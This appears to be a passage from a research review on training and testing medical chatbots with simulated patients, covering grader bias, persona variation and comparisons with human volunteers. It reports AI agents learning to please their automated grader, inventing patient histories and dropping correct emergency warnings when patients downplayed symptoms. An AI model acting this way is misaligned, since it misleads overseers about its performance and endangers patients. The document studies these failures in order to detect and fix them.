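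CRAFT-MD is especially useful because it separates diagnosis from information-gathering. When the model received all the facts at the start and had to name the disease, its accuracy rose from 81.3% to 84.5% after training. When it had to obtain the facts by talking to a simulated patient, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.8%. *ResidencyRL* interprets the larger gain in conversation as a sign of better information-gathering. But most of that gain also appeared when the model already had all the facts, and the extra 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. The model was still 21.7 points less accurate after training when it had to ask for the facts, compared with 23.2 points before.

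The results are similarly mixed on more complex cases. On 120 three-visit cases, the score for management reasoning rose from 80.1% to 88.4%, while a combined score for diagnosis and management barely changed (90.4% to 90.7%). On 300 cancer cases written by oncologists, the trained agent gave more complete and accurate advice, but there was no significant difference in safety and triage. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had graded the training conversations, also graded both tests.

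The strongest evidence of improvement came from clinicians, who compared transcripts from the trained and original models in 97 cases without knowing which was which. Both models used instructions and tools that experts had already tuned for the original. The clinicians preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of cases and the original in 10.3%. They judged the trained model's information-gathering more complete in 90.7% of cases. On the safety of the management plan, more than half of the comparisons were ties, and the clinicians preferred the original in only 3.1%. The two models did not differ significantly in how often they invented facts.

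These ratings are good evidence that the improvement isn't limited to the language-model grader's scores. But the clinicians were reading conversations with simulated patients, and a thorough history looks good in a transcript even if a real patient would have left before the end. In one case, involving a suspected mini-stroke, the original model cut the questioning short and then invented a medical history for its notes. The trained agent asked questions for ten turns before sending the patient to emergency care. *ResidencyRL* counts this as an improvement without a meaningful delay, but the actual delay would depend on how quickly a frightened patient types.

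### How training can widen the simulation gap

Training can widen the gap even while it makes an agent better with real patients. Suppose simulated patients give a drug's name only when asked, and training raises the share of consultations in which the agent asks for it from 40% to 95%. In simulation, the share in which the agent learns the name rises by the same amount.

With the earlier figures for real patients (30% volunteer the name, and 70% of the others can give it when asked), the agent's success rises from

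0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 50%

to

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 77%

With these invented numbers, real patients benefit about half as much as the simulation suggests. The simulation gap goes from −10 points before training to +18 after, so the test first understates the agent's success and then overstates it.

The agent could also learn to neglect questions that work well on real people. In *ResidencyRL*'s history-taking cases, asking whether there is anything else the doctor should know never reveals the hidden fact, though many real patients would mention it when asked this. The reward for communication favours open questions, but asking them doesn't help the agent find the hidden fact.

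A simulated patient that tells the truth whenever the agent asks directly creates a similar problem, because checking an answer a second time never improves the diagnosis. The attempts that GRPO compares will then receive about the same reward whether or not the agent checks, and a length penalty may discourage checking. Real patients forget, misunderstand and conceal things, so an agent that has learned to accept the first answer may do worse with them.

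A simulated patient that breaks its own rules may also teach the agent bad habits. The patient in the lisinopril case, for example, answered two questions at once. Oncologists who reviewed the trained agent found that it repeatedly asked several questions in one turn, which they thought might overwhelm someone facing a cancer diagnosis. Simulated patients that answered every question may have encouraged this habit, though the model may already have had it before training.

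These effects are all inferred from how the training works, but there is more direct evidence that an agent can learn to suit its grader. *ResidencyRL* compared clinicians' preferences with an automated grader's scores in 97 cases. Where clinicians preferred the trained agent to the original, the grader scored it higher by a median of 0.61 points on a five-point scale. In the 12 cases where they did not, the grader still scored it higher by a median of 0.31 points. *ResidencyRL* says this bias probably arose because training had optimised the agent against similar graders. Twelve cases is a small sample, but the result is a good reason to distrust the size of any improvement that only the grader has measured.

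Evidence about the simulated user has to come from outside medicine. Even there, many studies cannot supply it because they use the same simulated user for training and testing. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), for example, training raised a small customer-service agent's success rate from 30.8% to 71.8%. But DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing, so the result does not show how much of the gain depends on that particular simulated customer.

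Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, went further by testing with a different simulated user and with people. They trained copies of one small general-purpose assistant, changing only the simulated user each copy trained with. One simulated user was a language model prompted to act as a person, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages people had sent to chatbots. Afterwards, 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

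| Assistant | Score with the prompted user | Score with the fine-tuned user | How often people chose it over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained on the prompted user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained on the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The first two columns are scores out of 100 given by language models. Training on the prompted user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people liked the result no better than the untrained assistant. Training on the fine-tuned user produced a modest but real improvement. The experiment does not show exactly what the first assistant had learned to exploit, and helping with blog posts and personal statements is very different from talking to a patient about chest pain. Still, it shows that an assistant can improve greatly in simulation without people liking it any better.

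### Countermeasures

An obvious remedy is to vary the patients so that no single habit works on all of them. *ResidencyRL* varies them with personas and adversarial cases, and its agent missed fewer red flags after training. But adversarial cases made up 2% of the training mix, and the team did not train a version without them, so the improvement may have come from the rest of the mix. Suh and colleagues tested variation more directly. The assistant they trained with the simplest prompted user won 55.4% of comparisons against the untrained assistant on a benchmark built from real chatbot conversations. Adding personas to the simulated user raised this to 61.3%, while starting each training conversation with a real person's message raised it to 59.9%. Both were below the 68.4% won by the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. The team did not test these variants with people.

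Variation can also come from the rules of the consultation. Feng and colleagues gave the agent a random limit of between 2 and 10 turns in each training conversation. An agent trained with a fixed limit scored only 1.2% lower under that limit, but it kept to the same length when they later allowed more or fewer turns. Randomizing the limit is easy and worth copying, since real patients differ in how long they will stay.

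Developers can also hold back some simulated patients for testing, preferably ones that run on models from other families. An agent that has learned one model's quirks should then score lower. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, switching to the fine-tuned simulated user correctly identified the weaker of the two trained assistants. Yet that assistant still scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, an improvement that people did not notice. Held-out simulated patients are therefore more useful for finding which agent is more fragile than for showing that an agent has improved. The two simulated users in this experiment also came from the same model family and shared their graders, so a more independent test might have matched people's judgement more closely.

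*MIMESIS* (2026) tests against a wider range of models. It trains its simulated user on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Agents trained with this simulated user outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine held-out simulated users. This consistency is encouraging, but the nine language models may share faults that people do not have.

The model that grades the final test should differ from the one that supplied the reward. Suh and colleagues used three models from other developers to grade their benchmark. The assistant trained on the simplest prompted user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time, much closer to the 50.6% found with people than one would expect from the 20-point gain in training. The benchmark also used real conversations, so the change of graders may not fully explain the closer match.

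*ResidencyRL* used Gemini models for the agent, the patients, the cases and the grading, so its comparison by clinicians is especially important. It suggests improving the grader as the agent improves, but acknowledges that without outside clinical judgement both could come to miss the same problems.

Training on simulated users that have learned from real dialogue is the best-supported countermeasure, because it is the only one here that led to an assistant people preferred. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) also favours adjusting the simulator to behave more like real users, since an agent can exploit faults such as the simulator's tendency to agree with the agent's mistakes. More data from people may help more than a larger model. Suh and colleagues found that using larger models as the simulated user significantly improved the resulting assistant when the simulated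 user was fine-tuned on human messages, but not when it was only prompted.

For medicine, the dialogue should ideally come from people talking to a chatbot, as it did for Suh's fine-tuned user, because patients are probably more forthcoming in clinic visits. Real dialogue also improves only the side of the conversation that is trained on it. Feng and colleagues first fine-tuned their agent on 1,000 consultations derived from real ones, and its score was 5.5% lower without this step. But their simulated patient was an ordinary prompted model, so the agent saw realistic examples of doctors' questions but may not have received realistic answers to its own.

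A simulated user may also become less realistic as training proceeds, because the agent begins to ask questions unlike any in the original dialogues and the simulated user has no human examples of how to respond. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulated user periodically, or starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and keeping them short.

None of these measures has shown that a medical agent trained in simulation works better with real patients. *ResidencyRL* calls this an open question and says answering it will require tests with patient actors and prospective clinical studies. Google has not released the trained model, so outside researchers would need the company's cooperation to run them.

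## Using difficult simulated patients to find failures

One simulated conversation can reveal a dangerous fault in a chatbot if a real patient could have written the same messages, even if nobody knows how many patients would. For example, a chatbot might tell a simulated pregnant woman that her bleeding needs emergency care, then agree that she can wait when she says it has stopped.

Simulation is a good way to look for such faults. Nobody could ethically ask a woman who is bleeding to argue for staying at home just to test whether the chatbot ends up agreeing. User complaints may not reveal the problem, because someone who wanted reassurance and got it will probably be pleased.

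A failing conversation should be plausible, consistent with the case file, and one that a competent clinician could have handled better. If a simulated patient denies a key symptom no matter how kindly the agent asks, a missed diagnosis is weak evidence that the agent is at fault.

### Changing the patient but not the illness

An agent that fails with a difficult patient might have failed with a cooperative one too. The developer can test whether communication made the difference by keeping the case file fixed and changing only the persona. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), for example, uses the same clinical note for all of a case's personas but varies their health literacy, emotional tone, command of the language and occupation.

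*ELICITED* (2026) sets out the same idea formally. The model draws each of the patient's replies from a distribution that depends on three things:

Pr(reply | facts the patient could report, persona, conversation so far)

The persona can change the phrasing, the amount of detail and how confidently the patient remembers, but it cannot add, remove or alter a fact. The agent may still receive different information, because a patient may not mention a fact they know.

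*PersonaChatBench* measured how much a patient's persona affects the performance of 20 recent models. One of its patients is informed and forthcoming, while another is private, short of time and new to medical matters. With the same clinical facts, every model covered more of the expected lines of inquiry with the forthcoming patient, by an average of 7.08 points out of 100. The gap in the facts obtained was larger, at 15.93 points. In one case, the forthcoming patient volunteered examination findings, blood results and an MRI scan that the private patient never mentioned, and coverage was 90 with the forthcoming patient, compared with 55 with the private one.

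A developer therefore needs to check which facts reached the agent. If the agent got the same facts from both patients but gave different advice, it probably misread the wording or reacted to the tone. If it never learned a fact, it may need to ask better questions. The two patients in *PersonaChatBench* also differ in several traits at once, so comparing them can't show whether privacy, haste or inexperience made the agent do worse.

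*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates a single behaviour more precisely. It simulates teenagers asking chatbots about mental health, and runs each conversation until the chatbot does something the teenager could respond to, such as refusing a request. It then continues copies of the conversation with different responses from the teenager, so everything before that point is identical. When the teenager pushed back, failures to keep to safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. The method can only test pushback in conversations where the chatbot set a limit.

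A difference in results between two personas can also be due to chance, because a language model may answer the same message differently each time. Suppose an agent chooses the right urgency 80% of the time with either persona. If the developer runs each persona once per case, one result will be right and the other wrong in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of cases, even though the persona makes no difference. The developer therefore needs to run each version of a case several times.

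### Personas based on real conversations

Real conversations are the best guide to which personas to test. In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 conversations between patients and chatbots and found wide variation in how people communicated and expressed emotion. Most of the team works at Verily Health, which has its own AI health assistant.

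They then built a simulated patient that models clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style separately. A developer could therefore give the same chest pain to a calm patient and a frightened one, or have a frightened patient write either long messages or single words. Conversational strategy matters too because, as Matos and colleagues note, an embarrassed patient may leave out a symptom unless the agent asks about it sensitively.

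Fifteen people tried to tell the simulated conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, not much better than guessing. This test of realism is more relevant than a comparison with patient actors because the real conversations came from people talking to a chatbot, but the test does not measure variation.

The main experiment used five personas and 1,164 cases that clinicians had graded. Four language models assessed how urgently the patients needed care, and the patients' communication style could significantly alter the models' decisions. Matos and colleagues warn that systems designed for idealised conversations may perform worse in use and widen health disparities. Disparities would widen if, for instance, most of the patients an agent misjudges had little education.

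The result is a good reason to include several personas in any test of triage. Developers should count overestimates and underestimates of urgency separately. An agent could be equally accurate for anxious and terse patients, yet send anxious patients to hospital unnecessarily and tell terse patients who need urgent care to stay at home. The second error is far more dangerous.

In *BayesBench* (2026), patients with the same condition exaggerate their symptoms, play them down or describe them accurately. The models could infer a patient's style from the messages, but did not reliably use it to correct their judgement of urgency. MIT News reported in 2025 that typing errors and extra spaces in patients' messages can also make a model's treatment recommendations less accurate.

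### Making communication harder while keeping the facts

Mansouri and colleagues built VeriSim, which gives a simulated patient up to six barriers to communication: poor memory, limited health literacy, strong emotion, rambling, reluctance to disclose embarrassing facts, and fixed beliefs about the diagnosis. Each barrier has five levels. For example, a patient with poor memory occasionally forgets minor details at level 1 and confuses the order of events at level 3.

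A model told to be confused may invent symptoms, so VeriSim checks every reply before the agent sees it. First, one call to a language model splits the reply into separate medical claims. Software then looks up related terms in a large medical vocabulary, and a second call decides whether the patient's record supports each claim. For example, "my blood pressure pill" passes if the record includes the drug metoprolol, but "my diabetes pill" fails if the patient has no diabetes. When a claim fails, the simulated patient has to try again. After two failed retries, it says only that it isn't sure.

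The checks reduced the rate of invented facts from 24.2% to 6.7%. Two clinicians labelled 79 of 200 claims as invented, and the checker caught 71 of them. Even if every conversation with an invented fact had led to a wrong diagnosis, invented facts would explain less than half of the smallest fall in accuracy.

That fall, from 84.5% to 69.2%, was for Qwen-2.5-72B. The much smaller Mistral-7B had the largest fall, from 58.0% to 33.5%. Conversations also became 34% to 55% longer. Models with extra medical training were hardly more robust than general models of similar size. All seven were open models that are now old, so scores may fall less for newer ones.

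Mansouri and colleagues classified the wrong diagnoses by cause. In 43.6% of them, irrelevant information misled the agent, as when a patient with pneumonia talks about a family trip and the agent pursues infections caught while travelling. In 38.2%, the agent did not clarify a vague everyday term such as "sugar problems". In the remaining 18.2%, it settled on a diagnosis too soon. These causes are probably more useful to a developer than the fall in accuracy, because they help identify what to fix.

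Some of the lost accuracy may have been unavoidable, though. In one example, a clear-headed patient says that the pain began three days ago, on Tuesday morning. The same patient with a poor memory says it began last week, or perhaps the week before. VeriSim accepts this answer as true to the record because it adds no symptom, but the answer gives the agent the wrong date. No doctors interviewed the same patients in the experiment, so we don't know how much better a good clinician would have done.

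Another example shows why people should still read the transcripts. A frightened 21-year-old man with early HIV infection starts by describing a terrible headache, which isn't among the symptoms listed for the case. The agent asks about the headache and later misdiagnoses him with infectious mononucleosis.

### Patients who talk an agent out of a warning

A chatbot can recognise an emergency and still fail a few messages later. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots: one on children's hearing in South Africa, one on diabetes and lifestyle in Kenya, and one that screens people in India for a breathing exercise programme. They ran each chatbot on a medical model, MedGemma, and on either ChatGPT or Claude. Another Claude model played the patients and parents, for up to ten turns per conversation.

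All three underlying models tended to withdraw a correct warning when the person downplayed the problem. *ResidencyRL* trains its agent on patients who downplay their problems. The table gives three of Mittal and colleagues' examples.

| Emergency | How the person played it down | Chatbot's reply at first | Chatbot's reply after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baby moving less, at 32 weeks of pregnancy | She had felt a few small movements, and babies sleep a lot | This can be normal | This is an emergency |
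| Bleeding at 18 weeks of pregnancy | It followed sex and had stopped | It is usually not a problem | It can still be a warning sign |
| Possible meningitis in a child with an ear infection | Light was bothering the child less | The infection could be clearing up | It could not say that waiting was safe, but it advised only a visit to a clinic or pharmacy soon |

Feeling the baby move and being less sensitive to light are both new clinical information, although Mittal and colleagues describe these as cases in which the person adds none. The chatbot's mistake was to treat these facts as enough to cancel the warning. Clinicians should decide beforehand which new facts, if any, would justify less urgent advice.

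The person might also mention the cost of a wasted trip, the lack of pain, a partner still at work, or something reassuring on the internet. An agent could resist one of these arguments and yield to the next. In the bleeding case, the revised Kenyan chatbot resisted six in a row.

At first, the Kenyan chatbot kept to its warning in only 2 of 9 scenarios of this kind. After four rounds of testing and repair, both versions kept to it in all of them. The improvement looks real but is hard to measure, because the team added scenarios between rounds and the chatbot retained information from earlier simulated patients until the last round. It once addressed a farmer as a new mother because the previous scenario had featured one.

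Some failures that looked like bad medical judgement came from the software around the model. When the chatbot referred someone to a clinician, the software ended the session and returned the person to the main menu. In one conversation, the patient then wrote that voices were telling her to harm her baby, but neither the chatbot nor a human received the message. Changing the model's instructions could not fix this, so the developers had to change the software to keep the conversation open and pass it to a human operator. A transcript alone may not reveal such a cause, so developers also need a record of what the software did after each message.

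### A procedure for finding failures

The following procedure draws on these studies.

1. Choose behaviours that real patients show. Look for them in transcripts, and ask people who work with the intended patients. For SIM-UT, the staff who ran each chatbot compared the personas with samples of earlier conversations and had them revised until they seemed representative. Write resistance and vagueness into the persona explicitly, because simulated patients are otherwise too cooperative.

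2. Combine each behaviour with cases in which a mistake would be serious, such as a heart attack or bleeding in pregnancy. Run every case with a cooperative patient too, for comparison. Eight behaviours and a cooperative version, applied to 15 cases and repeated ten times, make 1,350 conversations. Include some mild illnesses, so that an agent cannot pass by sending everyone to hospital.

3. Repeat each combination. If an agent fails in a share f of runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs in 10% of runs, one run has a 10% chance of finding it, ten runs have a 65% chance and 29 runs have a 95% chance. Save every message and the settings, so that someone else can examine the failure.

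4. Have clinicians read each failing conversation. They should judge whether a real patient could have caused the failure, whether the replies fit the case file, and whether the agent should have done better. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians read 32 conversations and considered whether a real primary care patient could plausibly have said each of the patient's lines. They answered yes for 93.8% of them. Clinicians should consider the whole conversation as well, because six excuses may each be plausible while one patient making all six is not.

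5. Settle disagreements about the right answer. When a chatbot referred a woman with vaginal bleeding for clinician review instead of emergency care, SIM-UT's evaluation team thought this was one level too low. The clinical lead considered it a complete miss. At least two clinicians should set the correct urgency before testing starts, preferably without seeing the agent's answer.

6. Find the cause, fix it and test again. Start with the conversation that failed, then try different wording and other illnesses, since the fix may work only for the phrases that prompted it. If the agent used to fail in 10% of runs, there is a 12% chance of seeing no failures in 20 new runs even if the fix did nothing. Rerun the older tests as well, along with some in which the patient gives a good reason to lower the urgency. Repeat all this whenever the underlying model changes.

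This search can be quick. One round of SIM-UT ran 19 to 37 scenarios on each version of a chatbot and took a few hours, although clinicians still had to review the results.

### When exaggerated patients mislead

Agents fail more easily when simulated patients are more extreme. A developer who ranks problems by how often they appear in testing may therefore first fix problems that are rare in real use and leave common ones in place.

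In an invented example, one patient in 500 angrily rejects every diagnosis, and the agent makes a serious mistake with 60% of them. One patient in five describes a medicine only vaguely, and the agent makes an equally serious mistake with 3% of those. In 100 test conversations with each type, the developer would expect 60 failures with angry patients and three with vague ones. Among 10,000 real patients, the developer would expect 12 failures with angry patients and 60 with vague ones.

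Combining too many difficulties makes the problem worse. The table gives VeriSim's results for Qwen-2.5-72B, with realism rated out of 5.

| Barriers per patient | Correct diagnoses | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| One | 74.8% | 4.18 |
| Two | 69.2% | 4.05 |
| Three | 66.5% | 3.71 |

Adding a third barrier lowered the agent's accuracy by only 2.7 points but made the patients noticeably less realistic, so Mansouri and colleagues chose two barriers for their main experiment.

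Fixing an agent's failures with extreme patients can also make it worse with ordinary ones. An agent that has learned to expect concealment may ask an honest patient the same question three times. One that has learned to ignore reassurance may send people to hospital after they have cleared up a simple misunderstanding. Testing with the cooperative patients and mild illnesses in the procedure should reveal some of these problems.

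Some serious failures occur even when the patient isn't difficult. The Kenyan chatbot's software sometimes closed a conversation when the patient said "thanks", even if a warning was still unresolved. In one case, a woman with possible high blood pressure after giving birth lost contact this way. In India, MedGemma handled English well but missed important phrases when people mixed Hindi and English, as many of the programme's users do every day. For example, it missed the Hindi for "only for a week".

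A search should therefore include polite patients, brief ones and people who write in their usual mixture of languages. When deciding what to repair first, developers should consider how severe the harm would be and roughly how common the behaviour is, using transcripts from the intended patients where possible. *PersonaChatBench* warns that nobody has measured how common its personas are, so a large gap between two of them doesn't show which failure to repair first. Rough frequencies are enough for setting priorities, but estimating the agent's actual failure rate takes much better data. A rare failure that could kill someone may still need to be repaired first, especially if the repair is as simple as keeping a conversation open.

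## Testing whether simulated results predict results with people

The most direct way to test whether simulated scores predict an agent's performance with people is to run the agent on the same cases with simulated patients and with people. Few teams do this, because recruiting people removes much of the advantage of simulation. The main medical example is the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, which compared volunteers, simulated patients and language models working alone on the same ten scenarios.

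### The Oxford study

Three doctors wrote the scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario gave symptoms, lifestyle, medical history and some irrelevant details. The doctors revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each scenario, and any condition on their combined list counted as relevant.

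The volunteers were UK adults recruited online. They imagined the scenario was happening to them, then said which service they needed and which conditions they had considered. Three groups consulted a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group mostly used search engines or went straight to trusted websites, such as the National Health Service's. Each volunteer completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

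Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models. For the simulation, they had GPT-4o play the patient, consult each of the three models and answer the same two questions. They ran this ten times for each scenario and model, making 300 conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
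| Simulated patients consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Volunteers consulting the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

Volunteers using a language model did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming a relevant condition, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. Tests with simulated patients overestimated the performance of volunteers using a model by at least 13 percentage points on level of care and 26 on conditions.

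On level of care, the simulated patients scored almost the same as the models did alone, so adding a simulated patient made the test look more like a consultation but did not make it harder. One possible reason is that GPT-4o, which played the patients, can often choose the right level of care by itself (64.7% of the time in this study). It was instructed that it had no medical knowledge, but it may have used that knowledge anyway when answering the questions.

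### Where the volunteers lost information

The first problem was that volunteers left out information when they described the scenario to the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of these conversations, compared with about 95% when they were given the full text. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that in 16 the volunteer's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the volunteer mentioned more symptoms later. The volunteers had the whole scenario in writing and could have copied it out.

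The volunteers' wording also affected GPT-4o's advice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two volunteers who told it about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of the haemorrhage. GPT-4o correctly advised seeking immediate help when one reported having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", but suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room when the other described a "terrible headache".

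The models contributed to the problem by leaving the volunteers to decide what was worth mentioning. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 12 of the longest conversations using a method designed to assess medical school applicants. The models were generally polite, but they rarely asked the targeted questions that a doctor would.

More information was lost between the model's suggestions and the volunteer's answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two thirds of conversations, but volunteers named one in only about a third of their answers. Conversations included an average of 2.21 suggested conditions, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions volunteers listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

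A dialogue agent that interviews the patient and ends with one clear recommendation might be more likely to reach the right answer and to get it across to the patient. There is good evidence that interviewing improves accuracy. In *SymptomAI* (2026), Breda, Yousif and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who had symptoms of their own, to one of five agents. The four agents that drew out more information before giving a final list of diagnoses were significantly more accurate than the one that let the user lead. With both simulated patients and people, validators should record separately whether the agent reached the right answer and whether the patient came away with it, because a single overall score can't show which part of the simulation is wrong.

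### What the simulated scores predicted

A simulation that overstates every score by the same amount would still be useful, because a validator could subtract that amount. Bean and colleagues therefore checked whether scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were also easier for volunteers. For each model, they fitted a straight line to the scores on the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients score ten points higher on one scenario than another, volunteers also tend to score ten points higher. A slope of 0.3 means that they tend to score only three points higher.

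| Model consulted | Slope for level of care | Slope for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

Only the first slope for level of care is clearly above zero. For conditions, the simulated scores did not detectably predict the volunteers' scores, but with only ten scenarios, the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

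The simulated patients were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, they chose the right level of care in either all ten conversations or none. This fits the low variation that *The Average Patient* found in questionnaire answers.

Because the results are so consistent, repeating a conversation ten times adds very little information. Bean and colleagues give the simulated patients' 57.3% a margin of error of 5.6 points, which treats the 300 conversations as independent. If each of the 30 combinations counted as one result, the margin would be about 18 points. Even that is probably too small for predicting scores on new scenarios, because the combinations share the same ten scenarios.

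Exam scores were no better at predicting results with people. The team tested the models on 236 licensing questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where the volunteers using it scored below 20%.

### Objections to the Oxford study

The volunteers took part between August and October 2024, so the models are now old. Some of the models' failures seem unlikely in a current product. In one conversation that Amelung and colleagues published, a volunteer asks twice whether they need to be seen that day, and both times the model replies that it could not find the information.

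Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but they say it is unclear whether people will get better results from them. Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the study, told Science News that the models already knew so much medicine that improving their knowledge would be difficult. "The problem was interaction with people," he said. His argument is convincing for identifying conditions, which the models did correctly about 95% of the time on their own. It is weaker for choosing the level of care, where the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time and better medical judgement could have helped.

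*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement with newer versions. The most accurate, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. No patients or volunteers took part, so the result doesn't show how people would use the advice. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) had no human participants either.

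A separate experiment with people also suggests that interaction is the problem. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues asked laypeople to judge how urgent a case was before and after using a tool. Their accuracy barely changed with a language model (54.8% before and 54.2% after), but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with a good symptom checker, an app built for this purpose. So people can benefit from automated advice, at least when the tool suits the task. Nobody seems to have repeated the full Oxford comparison, including simulated patients, with current models.

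Another objection is that the simulated patient was too simple. Bean and colleagues adapted its minimal instructions from CRAFT-MD, which they considered the state of the art, and gave it no persona or disclosure rule. They also registered their plan for the human experiment before deciding to add the simulation. Their result is therefore good evidence against a common kind of simulated patient, but much weaker evidence against the more elaborate ones developers have built since. Those need the same test, because Zhou and colleagues found when they rewrote their simulated customer's instructions that more lifelike behaviour does not guarantee better predictions.

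The volunteers were also not ill. Bean and colleagues chose written scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and acknowledge that these leave out the stress and urgency of having the symptoms. They recommend more realistic tests once models succeed in this one. It is hard to say whether people who are ill would do better or worse than the volunteers. They know their symptoms first-hand and have more reason to persist than a volunteer earning £2.25, but they may be frightened, and nobody has written out the relevant facts for them.

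This objection matters less for prediction. The simulated patients and the volunteers worked from the same text, which should have made the volunteers easier to imitate than real patients. The Oxford Internet Institute wants testing with diverse, real users, and compares it to the clinical trials that new medicines must pass.

### The same comparison in customer service

Zhou and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in customer service, with many more simulated users. They tested 31 language models as the customer and had three people attempt each task. Besides comparing average success rates, they sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people in each group. The calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of tasks in each group. An error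 of 0.10 means that the two rates differed by ten percentage points on average.

Of the 16 simulated customers in the main results, GPT-4o had the lowest calibration error, at 0.096, close to the 0.081 between one group of people and another. But its communication style was among the least human, scoring 31.5 out of 100 for similarity. GPT-5.1 was closer to people in style (47.3) and in how it reacted to mistakes, but its calibration error was 0.172. An unrealistic simulated user can therefore predict success rates better than a more realistic one, so a developer who chose between these two by reading transcripts might well choose the worse predictor.

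A simulation can have a low calibration error without identifying which tasks the agent fails with people. Within a group of equally difficult tasks, the agent could fail one half with people and the other half with simulated customers, and the error would still be zero.

The comparison also depends on what counts as success. Software scored each conversation by checking whether the agent had left the company's database in the correct state. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the software marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. A medical agent could similarly match the reference diagnosis while leaving the patient unsure what to do.

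*Lost in Simulation*, by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), tests whether a simulation is equally accurate for different groups of people. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempted retail tasks from the same benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent. The team chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how many times (from zero to five) the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer.

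The agent's average success rate on these tasks was 50% with simulated customers, because of how the team chose the tasks, and 45.2% with American participants. These averages are close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

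Some of the first difference is probably due to chance. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so the agent would probably have completed some of the "impossible" tasks if the team had run the simulation again. Chance is a less likely explanation for the second difference, because the agent's average over all 115 retail tasks was 67.8%, and chance should on the whole move a task's result back towards that average. Validators can avoid the problem by using one set of simulated conversations to choose cases and another for the comparison.

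The simulation matched some groups less closely than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of white participants who spoke Standard American English, and the calibration error for them was 11.7 points. For Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English, the success rate was 39.4% and the error was 20.3 points. A developer who had checked the simulation only with the first group would still have been too confident about the second. Among people aged 18 to 34, the error was 18.9 points for Indian participants and 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. Most subgroups had only about 40 people, so chance could account for several points of error, and the smaller differences are uncertain.

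Changing the language model that played the customer also changed the agent's score, from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who updated the agent and the simulated customer at the same time could easily mistake a difference that large for an improvement in the agent.

### Medical students with human and simulated patients

In medical education, the student takes the place of the dialogue agent. Yanagita (2026) reports a trial in which 48 fifth-year medical students at Chiba University Hospital in Japan interviewed a patient played by a physician and one simulated by GPT-4o. Every student completed a depression case and an appendicitis case with each patient, in random order and at least three days apart. Two specialists then rated the interviews.

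The students scored 23.9 on average with the physician and 22.7 with GPT-4o. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may have little to do with how well GPT-4o played a patient. The students typed to GPT-4o but spoke with the physician in interviews recorded on video. Typing leaves out tone of voice and body language, which Yanagita suggests may have contributed to the lower scores.

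Other studies have partly separated the effect of the patient from the effect of the medium. In an earlier pilot, *Utility of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Japanese Medical Interview Training*, researchers transcribed the spoken interviews and gave all the transcripts the same layout before physicians scored them. This makes the scoring fairer, but the students still spoke in one interview and typed in the other. *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* describes a cleaner design, in which 20 students typed to both human and simulated patients through an interface that hid which was which.

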